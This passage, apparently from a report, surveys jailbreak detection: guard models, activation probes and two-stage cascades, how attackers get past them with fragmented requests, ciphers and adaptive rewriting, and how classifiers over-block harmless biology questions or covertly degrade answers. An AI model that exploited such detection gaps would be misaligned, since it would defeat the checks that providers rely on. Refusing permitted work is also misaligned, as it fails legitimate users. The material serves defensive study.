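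Reasoning did not always help. When Islam and colleagues added the two-sided reasoning but trained the model in the usual way on AEGIS2.0, its score on that collection fell from 83.9 to 77.8. Ordinary training gives every word of the output equal weight, so the long reasoning outweighed the few words of the verdict. They fixed this by averaging the errors separately for the reasoning, the verdict and the other parts of the output, which raised the score to 87.1. However, the version trained and tested on WildGuardMix gained less than one point over a version without reasoning. Reasoning also takes time to generate, and users of a public chatbot might have to wait for it before seeing an answer.

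*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that can learn about new attacks without retraining. One agent compares each request with a library of known jailbreak prompts. If it finds no close match, it consults summaries of jailbreak strategies that the system has collected from research papers. A second agent compares the chatbot's answer with examples of answers to successful jailbreaks. When the second agent catches an attack that the first one missed, the system can add the request to the library. Starting from an empty library, the system improved its detection rate from 3.3% to 80% after processing an average of 90 attacks. It can't learn this way from attacks that both agents miss.

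With a full library, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks against ChatGLM3-6B, with an F1 score of 95.8. Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%, with an F1 score of 83.5. Chang and colleagues chose old target models with weak protections to make the guard's effect easier to see, so the results don't show how much GuardrailAgent would add to a model that already refuses most jailbreaks. In the main test, the agents also relied on GPT-4.1-mini, so an operator copying this set-up would need to pay for calls to a commercial model.

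The harmless prompts in the test were easier to classify than real traffic. A chatbot wrote all 1,000 of them, and 100 were role-play variants of others. At the 0.1% flag rate that Anthropic used for calibration, the expected number of false positives is one. A test of this size can't distinguish that rate from one several times higher, and on a service with millions of daily messages the difference would affect thousands of users.

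### Why fixed test sets say little about new attacks

A detection rate is an average over the attacks the testers included, so a different mix of attacks can make a guard look better or worse. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, Prompt Guard, a small filter for requests, caught all of the attacks that used two well-known role-play templates and none of those in a common text encoding. Llama Guard 4 caught all of the encoded attacks but only about half of those that used one of the templates. GuardrailAgent's results varied less. It caught every attack based on the templates but only 70% to 77% of those from one method in which another model repeatedly rewrote the prompt.

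The same applies to figures for an unprotected model. In Anthropic's 2025 research, refusal training alone failed to stop 86% of the attempts in the automated test, but about 14% of the sampled red-team prompts. The model versions and the grading also differed, but Sharma and colleagues think the second figure was low because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. Even the helpful-only model, which doesn't try to refuse, gave a sufficiently harmful answer to 16% of those prompts.

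Test sets also become outdated as soon as developers respond to them. OpenAI tested several models without their classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is harder to jailbreak, but this comparison favors it. OpenAI's attacker models had written the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts also came from attackers that had helped to generate Astra's training data. The other half came from an attacker that OpenAI held out to check whether the improvement carried over. That half is a better test, but its prompts still cannot change in response to Astra.

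A real attacker can adjust after a failure and try again. If 4.4% of attempts succeed, as in Anthropic's automated test, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.956²⁰, or about 59%. One harmful answer is much less useful than a jailbreak that works on every question, and no single transformation of the text in Anthropic's test got answers to all ten questions. But attempts are not really independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed sooner than this calculation suggests, and one who finds a technique that works can use it again.

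The 2025 classifiers did well on a test that missed one of their weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues had excluded the test's techniques from the training data, and some of the attacks were entirely new, but the classifiers still blocked about 95% of the attempts. People then attacked the system directly and got past it by combining fragmented requests with disguised answers. The test set had too few examples of that combination to reveal the problem, presumably because nobody had yet thought to look for it.

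Fixed sets are more useful for comparing two versions of the same classifier, or for checking that an update has not reintroduced an old vulnerability. OpenAI replays known jailbreaks against its new models for this purpose and found no material regressions with Astra. But its automated searches for new techniques found additional jailbreaks, which it then had to fix.

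## Probes that read the model's internal activity, and two-stage screening

A text classifier has to process a conversation that the chatbot has already processed. A linear probe avoids most of this repeated work by using the chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers first used probes to study what information a neural network holds at each stage of its computation, and chatbot providers have since adapted them as detectors.

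### What a probe computes

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer passes a long list of activations to the next one. One activation rarely means much by itself, but the pattern across thousands of them reflects what the model has worked out about the text so far, such as its language or its subject. If harmful exchanges tend to produce different patterns from harmless ones, a weighted sum can pick up the difference:

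p = sigmoid(W · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. W · a is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and adding b gives a total called the logit. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the logit into a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives about 0.95.

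Training a probe fits W and b to labelled examples and leaves the chatbot unchanged, so the provider can replace the probe without retraining the chatbot.

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe used activations from every layer, and it rose as they removed layers. The probe stopped more attacks than a text classifier made from a very small model, and almost as many as one made from Claude Haiku 4.5.

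It also stopped improving after training on about a quarter of the available data, perhaps because a weighted sum is too simple to learn much from extra examples.

### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

Like the answer classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system, the probe gives a score at every token, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how quickly these chances add up. If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Scores at neighbouring tokens are far from independent, but an answer can contain hundreds of tokens, and one unusually high score could cut it off.

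Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so the probe gives a high score only if the signs of harm persist. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. On the live service they use an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit into the previous average, so the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits.

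Another problem is that each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but one then explains how to make a weapon and the other stays harmless. The first answer is labelled 1 and the second 0. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate towards 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is dangerous.

To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to errors at the tokens the probe found most suspicious. The weight at token t is

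wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ / τ)

where zₜ is the averaged logit at that token, the sum runs over all the scored tokens j in the exchange, and τ is a setting that controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. They used τ = 1. For three tokens with logits of −4, 0 and 3, the weights would be about 0.001, 0.05 and 0.95. The harmless opening of a dangerous answer therefore contributes almost nothing to the error, and the probe can score it as harmless without a penalty. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the probe's worst false alarm. That suits a live service, where one flag is enough to stop the answer.

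Each change reduced the attack success rate, and the two together reduced it most. The combination also beat the training method from Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which moved gradually towards the highest score so far.

A developer can also label smaller pieces of text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. They had a language model divide long conversations with AI agents into passages and label each one. The probe is a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier tokens forward, and it kept improving with more labelled passages, up to about a million.

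In one comparison, two otherwise identical probes were trained, one with a label for each passage and the other with a single label for each conversation. Both were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only thresholds with false-positive rates up to 10%. The probe trained on passage labels was much better at locating harmful requests, scoring 0.900 against 0.641. The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The extra labelling is therefore worthwhile mainly for a provider that wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment and let it continue after it has refused.

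### What a probe costs

For a hypothetical chatbot with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A small text classifier with four billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter, or about 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many. These sizes are illustrative, but the classifier would do more arithmetic than the probe at any realistic sizes.

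Running a probe still slows a real service, because the software has to pass the activations to the probe and hold back each piece of text until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured this with 64 people using Beam at once on four graphics processors. When the probe shared one of those processors, the service produced 4.8% less text, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the provider had to pay for the extra processor.

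A middle option between a probe and a separate classifier is to retrain only a copy of the chatbot's final layer as a classifier and reuse the rest of the chatbot's computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. It performed slightly better than a separate classifier that added about 25% to the chatbot's computation. Their best linear probes performed about as well as a classifier that added 2%. They tested all of these detectors only on recorded requests, not against attackers trying to evade them.

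### The two-stage system on live traffic

A cascade uses a cheap detector to screen all traffic and sends only the suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the average cost as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. They leave harmful traffic out of the calculation because there is so little of it.

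Anthropic's first cascade used two text classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so most of the compute went to screening harmless conversations. Replacing the first classifier with a probe removes nearly all of the first stage's compute. If the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic to a similar second stage, the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. Cunningham and colleagues report the same saving.

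They built this version to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an exchange classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe's logit is 2 (a probability of about 0.88) and the classifier's is −3 (about 0.05). The combined logit is −0.25, or a probability of 0.44. With a final threshold of 0.5, the system would let the answer continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it. The first threshold can therefore be quite low, because a false alarm from the probe uses some computing time but doesn't lead to a refusal unless the combined score is also high.

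Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, meaning that it scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges it received.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with its three predecessors. The table shows the compute used by the safeguards alone, as a percentage of what the previous generation's pair of separate classifiers used.

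| System | Computing cost | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the older safeguards added 23.7% to the chatbot's computation, as in Anthropic's 2025 test, the new system would add less than 1%. The probe accounts for only part of this reduction. Before Anthropic introduced it, a newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software had already cut the exchange classifier's computation by about two-thirds.

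The exchange classifier on its own refused about 12 fewer queries in every 100,000 than the new system. The older pair in the table is a closer comparison for the new system than the 0.38% reported in 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues emphasise. That pair is their own version of the 2025 design. The systems guarded different Claude models and ran at different times, so a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point may partly reflect what people were asking. The probe's clear advantage is that it made the protection use much less computing power while keeping refusals rare.

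Other companies use their detectors in a similar order. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring the company's internal agents with activation probes first and then a model-based reviewer.

### Why a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes

Cunningham and colleagues compared how the probe and the text classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts, to see whether they fail on the same cases. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, although all of them had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which tends to inflate the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

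Gao points out that a probe has no information that the text lacks, at least when the text classifier receives everything the chatbot received. The chatbot computes its activations from that text, so a perfect text classifier could do at least as well as any probe. Real classifiers are imperfect, however, and usually much smaller than the model they guard. A probe benefits from the larger model's capabilities, while a text classifier can combine clues in more complicated ways than the probe's weighted sum.

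Probes likely have an advantage against ciphers. The chatbot has to decode an enciphered request to answer it, so its activations may reflect the decoded meaning even when a smaller classifier can't make sense of the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which probes defended against ciphers better than language-model classifiers did.

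Researchers are still studying how much the original activations matter. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. Some monitors used the model's computations from the original conversation. Others used the same model's computations on a copy that the researchers had paraphrased, reformatted or given a new system prompt.

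The monitors with the original computations did best in every setting, but their AUC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the best alternative. The gap was larger for conversations in which paraphrasing changed what the model did. These monitors were more complex than linear probes, and the task was not jailbreak detection. Still, the small gap suggests that activations are useful to a provider mainly because they are already available, and less because they reveal something hidden.

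A probe and a second stage that make different mistakes can work better together, even without averaging their scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its more compute-intensive second stage alone. They think this happened because the probe screened out harmless requests that the second stage would have flagged by mistake, while missing few harmful ones.

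### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to study requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Unlike Anthropic's production probe, the probes in their study scored the request but not the answer.

Their main difficulty was long prompts. They trained most of the probes on short ones, but people also paste whole codebases into Gemini. In the tests with harmless long inputs, the average prompt had more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages over a prompt that long can miss a harmful request, because the request is a tiny part of the text. A probe that uses only the most suspicious token can instead flag harmless prompts, since almost any very long input contains something that looks suspicious out of context.

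As a compromise, the rolling-window probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It also learns how much weight to give each token within a window. An attention probe learns token weights too, but averages over the whole input. The table compares the rolling-window probe with some of the alternatives.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
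|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, using only the highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training the attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. Google used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for better designs. After trying about 2,500 designs, it closed roughly half the gap between the original attention probe and the best result that seemed possible.

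Kramár and colleagues also tested a linear probe with a moving average, a method they took from Anthropic's earlier research. It missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long inputs. Anthropic has since changed how it trains its probes, so this figure may not apply to the current ones. But Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with text classifiers, so that comparison doesn't cover very long inputs.

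Kramár and colleagues compared overall performance using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The rolling-window probe's error was 2.64%, slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

Google's researchers also combined the probe and the language model in a cascade, but with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to the language model. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, even the most suspicious exchanges go to the second stage before the system refuses them. When Google's system sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error was lower than that of either detector alone, although the error bars were wide.

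The probe was weaker on some less direct attacks. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%. The cascade can correct such a miss only if the probe is uncertain enough to pass the request on.

### Where probes fall short

Only someone who runs a model can use a probe on it, which includes a company that hosts an open-weight model itself. A company that builds a chatbot on another provider's API receives the model's text but not its activations, so it has to rely on the provider's probes or its own text classifier. A probe also works only for the model it was trained on, so the operator has to train a new one whenever it replaces that model, while one text classifier can guard several models.

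Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, which is another reason to let a second stage overrule the probe. In Google's cybersecurity tests, however, the rolling-window probe flagged only 6.7% of harmless short questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%.

Even the newest results depend heavily on whether testers count harmful passages or whole conversations. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe, which was trained for the task, detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that was only prompted to act as a classifier. They set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. When they counted whole conversations, the probe detected 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. The probe was therefore much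 better at locating harm within a conversation, but only slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any.

On isolated requests, which looked less like the probe's training data, the language models did better at low false-positive rates. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught only 57.6% of harmful requests but flagged just 0.13% of harmless ones. A provider with millions of users might well prefer Kimi K3's result.

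A probe with a good overall score can also fail completely at the threshold a provider needs. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether a small AI agent would obey an instruction planted in a tool's output. The probe had a high AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The test was small and addressed a different problem, but it is a good reason to ask for a probe's detection rate at a stated false-positive rate instead of its AUC.

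As with OpenAI's two tiers, the second stage never examines what the first lets through, so the probe's misses matter more than its false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker may find the weak first stage easier to fool than the strong second one, and would then get past both. Good results on recorded attacks can't rule this out. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attackers. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found that a published detector based on internal activity often failed against an attacker who adapted to it, although it had stopped every attack in some earlier tests. Anthropic's red-teaming is better evidence for its cascade, because the participants attacked the complete system and could change their approach when it blocked them.

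## Thresholds, false alarms and what happens after a flag

During its month-long trial, Anthropic's cascade flagged 0.05% of live traffic. How many of those flags were correct depends on how much prohibited traffic there was, which a provider can only estimate.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000,000 exchanges are truly prohibited. This is an assumption to make the arithmetic easy, not a measurement. A detector that flags 0.05% of the exchanges raises 500 flags. Even if it catches all 10 prohibited exchanges, the other 490 flags are false positives, so only 2% of the flags are right. In general,

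share of flags that are right = (share of traffic that is prohibited × detection rate) / flag rate

The detector in this example catches every prohibited exchange and wrongly flags only 0.049% of harmless ones. Most of its flags are still wrong, because harmless exchanges outnumber prohibited ones by about 100,000 to one. The share of correct flags depends heavily on the assumed number of prohibited exchanges. At the same flag rate, 20% of flags could be right if 100 exchanges per million were prohibited, but only 0.2% if one per million were.

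A provider that automatically banned the account behind every flag could shut out 490 legitimate users to stop ten offenders. Waiting for several flags on the same account helps, but only to a limited extent, because false flags tend to recur for the same users. If errors were independent, a legitimate user with 1,000 exchanges a month and a 0.049% chance of a false flag on each would have a 39% chance of at least one flag that month but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. But a virologist asks about viruses every day, and whatever set off the detector on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday. Counting flags would therefore make some specialists look like persistent offenders.

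Human reviewers could check each flag before the provider acts. At five minutes each, 500 flags per million exchanges would take about 42 hours to review, roughly one person's working week. A service with 100 million exchanges a day would need more than 500 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would see 49 false alarms for every real case. Another automated check can reduce the load. If it cleared 95% of the false flags but also wrongly cleared one of the ten real ones, reviewers would receive about 34 exchanges per million, of which 27% would be prohibited.

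### The safety margin

These calculations support a high threshold, but a provider that blocks only what it is nearly sure about will miss more disguised requests. Anthropic's safety margin lowers the threshold. Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of request.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
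| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis | Allow |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This makes false positives harder to count, because a classifier that blocks a harmless scan of a public server may be working as Anthropic intended, even though the user doesn't get an answer.

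The boundary also depends on other companies' models. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to let it find flaws that they can. As competitors' models improve, some requests should move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one.

A wide margin does little harm in a field where few people have legitimate work near the boundary, but much professional work in biology and security is close to it. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

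Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives a rough idea of what is at stake for defenders. It gave organisations that secure critical software access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards than Fable. These organisations found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Weaker tools would presumably have found some of those flaws, so the total does not measure how much defensive work the safeguards prevent.

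### Fable 5's biology filter

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and partly because the model had become better at real scientific work. In a test of predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, the company's newest models beat specialised protein models without having been trained for the task. This skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

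Anthropic knew that the filter would frustrate legitimate users. It estimated that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

At launch, all of Fable 5's safeguards together affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average hides how unevenly the blocks fell. The author of *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36%:

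| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the older model's own safeguards did not cause the blocks. With only 15 questions per subject, chance could explain the gap between high-school biology and virology, but not the gap between biology and mathematics. The author concluded that tutoring, coursework help and discussion of scientific papers were largely unusable in the affected fields.

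*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in one set of benchmarks, mostly on science questions. The testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The table shows zero for computer security, but those academic questions tested textbook knowledge. Questions that ask for practical security work would be more likely to trigger the classifier.

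Anthropic revised the biology filter on August 7. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. After retraining the classifier to match, it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. So Anthropic had tried to teach the classifier a finer distinction rather than simply raising the threshold, which would have let through more requests of every kind.

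In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical work. It still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The false-positive rate may have fallen by a different amount, because the remaining fallbacks included requests that Anthropic meant to block. Anthropic did not report how many of them were mistakes or whether the new classifier missed more harmful requests.

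The number of blocks fell further with Fable 5.2, released in November. According to early Anthropic figures reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two fields accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been in cybersecurity. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. They still stop penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research tasks.

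No comparable figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra appears to be public. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in the fall, handled challenging unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer unnecessary refusals. But SecureBio's test found that GPT-6 Astra refused more harmless biology requests than its predecessor. Both results can be true because OpenAI used a wide range of requests while SecureBio tested only biology, so unnecessary refusals could fall overall and still rise for biologists.

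### Responses to a flag

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the provider does next. Suppose a detector gives an accurate probability p that a request is harmful. Let H be the cost of answering a harmful request and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping the request is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + H)

If H is 99 times as large as C, the provider should act on any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a milder response burdens legitimate users only a fifth as much and stops the harm equally well, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. Nobody can put exact values on H and C, but the formula shows why a provider with a mild response can justify using it on requests that are less likely to be harmful.

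An outright refusal leaves a legitimate user with no answer. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal by default, but Anthropic tells them whether a safety classifier or the model itself refused and, if it was a classifier, which one. They can then choose to have the request sent to another model.

In Anthropic's apps, fallback is the default. According to a help page quoted by Constellation Research, users see a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. They lose only what the stronger model would have done better, which is probably nothing for a question about giraffes. Fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't provide the dangerous help. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' tests and safeguards, Fable 5 with fallback performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity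 tasks.

This gets harder as the fallback models improve. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 now have safeguards that send a narrow set of requests to a weaker model or block them. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the fallback Opus model unless the user switches back. Anthropic warns that switching back may trigger the safeguard again if the original request is still in the conversation.

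A provider can also pause a response for a second check, as OpenAI does. The check has to be automated, because few users would wait for a human reviewer.

Human review is more useful after the chatbot has answered, when the provider can look for attacks that no single exchange reveals, but the provider has to keep conversations to do this. Anthropic therefore requires 30 days' retention for all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable models, including business traffic. It logs human access to the data, deletes almost all of it after 30 days and uses it only for safety, which includes finding false positives. Some customers can't accept this requirement. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi lists it among the reasons not to use Fable, along with the "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions that are blocked.

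### The limit that users could not see

A provider can also make the model less helpful without telling the user. Anthropic did this at Fable 5's launch for one category of request, developing frontier language models. Examples included building systems for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and designing specialised AI chips. A Hacker News discussion of the *System Card* quotes its original wording: unlike the limits for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes Fable 5 as degrading its responses to such prompts.

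Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It did not expect its ban on building competing models to stop the developers most willing to break its terms.

AI researchers and developers immediately accused the company of "secret sabotage", Goldman (2026) reported on June 10 in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The safeguard now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, as Fable 5's other new safeguards do. The system card's changelog records the change on June 11, two days after the launch. In the revised card, Anthropic (2026) says that its classifiers narrowly target frontier development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

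If a provider silently weakens an answer instead of visibly blocking the request, an attacker may not realize that the attempt has failed. But a legitimate researcher may not notice either. Someone whose ordinary training code set off the detector would get a worse answer and could easily assume it was the best the model could do. They might build on a mistake, and they would have no reason to appeal. An outside tester would underestimate the model without knowing why. By contrast, Vals AI could see the fallbacks to Opus 4.8 and publish separate scores with and without them.

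Users who aren't told about a flag also can't complain when it is wrong, so the provider loses one of its best ways of finding out that the threshold is too low. This is a strong argument for telling users, because flags are often wrong when the target is rare.

### Checking the person instead of the text

Safeguards often visibly block work that security researchers consider harmless. van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes a session in Claude Code in which Opus 5.5's safeguards stopped a response and Opus 4.8 took over, although he hadn't intended to do anything offensive. The same thing had happened several times while he was tracing a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. He points out that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger one. According to the notice he received,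 the stronger safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity.

He still supports the restriction, because the knowledge he uses to find and report a flaw would also help someone exploit it. Anthropic gives a similar reply to such complaints. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work" and that it is trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. It defended the biology filter by saying that misuse could be catastrophic, and promised researchers a separate way to access the model.

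A better classifier can reduce mistakes over secure coding or giraffes, but it can do little about a penetration tester and a criminal who send the same request. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after reading the request = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of malicious users' requests that are of this kind, divided by the same share for legitimate users. In some dual-use work it may be close to 1, in which case reading the request barely changes the odds that the user is malicious. The provider can learn more by finding out who is asking, which changes the odds before it reads the request.

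Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does this for security work. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The Defense tier covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and is open to security teams, critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. The Red Team tier adds authorised penetration testing, but only organisations can apply. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight systems. According to Claims Journal, Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member.

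Van de Meer applied in September, before the expansion. He had to show a government photo ID, describe his intended use and provide evidence that others could check, including his blog and public profiles. Anthropic's safeguards team then reviewed the application. The programme was free. Approval applied to an organisation's account, so approval for a private account did not cover an employer's. Only an administrator could apply. Customers whose contracts prevented Anthropic from storing their data were excluded, and the programme was not available through Amazon Bedrock, one of the cloud services that sell access to Claude. Even approved users could not get help with ransomware or mass data theft.

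Requirements like these favour people who already have a reputation. A student learning penetration testing may have honest intentions but no published work, and an independent tester without an organisation can't enter the Red Team tier. A classifier's false-positive rate doesn't include these people, although the effect on them is similar to being wrongly flagged.

Biologists waited longer for a comparable route. At the June launch, Anthropic promised some biomedical researchers access within weeks. When Fable 5.1 was current, a report by the consultancy IntuitionLabs still described the Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only. By November, organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply for Mythos through an expanded version of the program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

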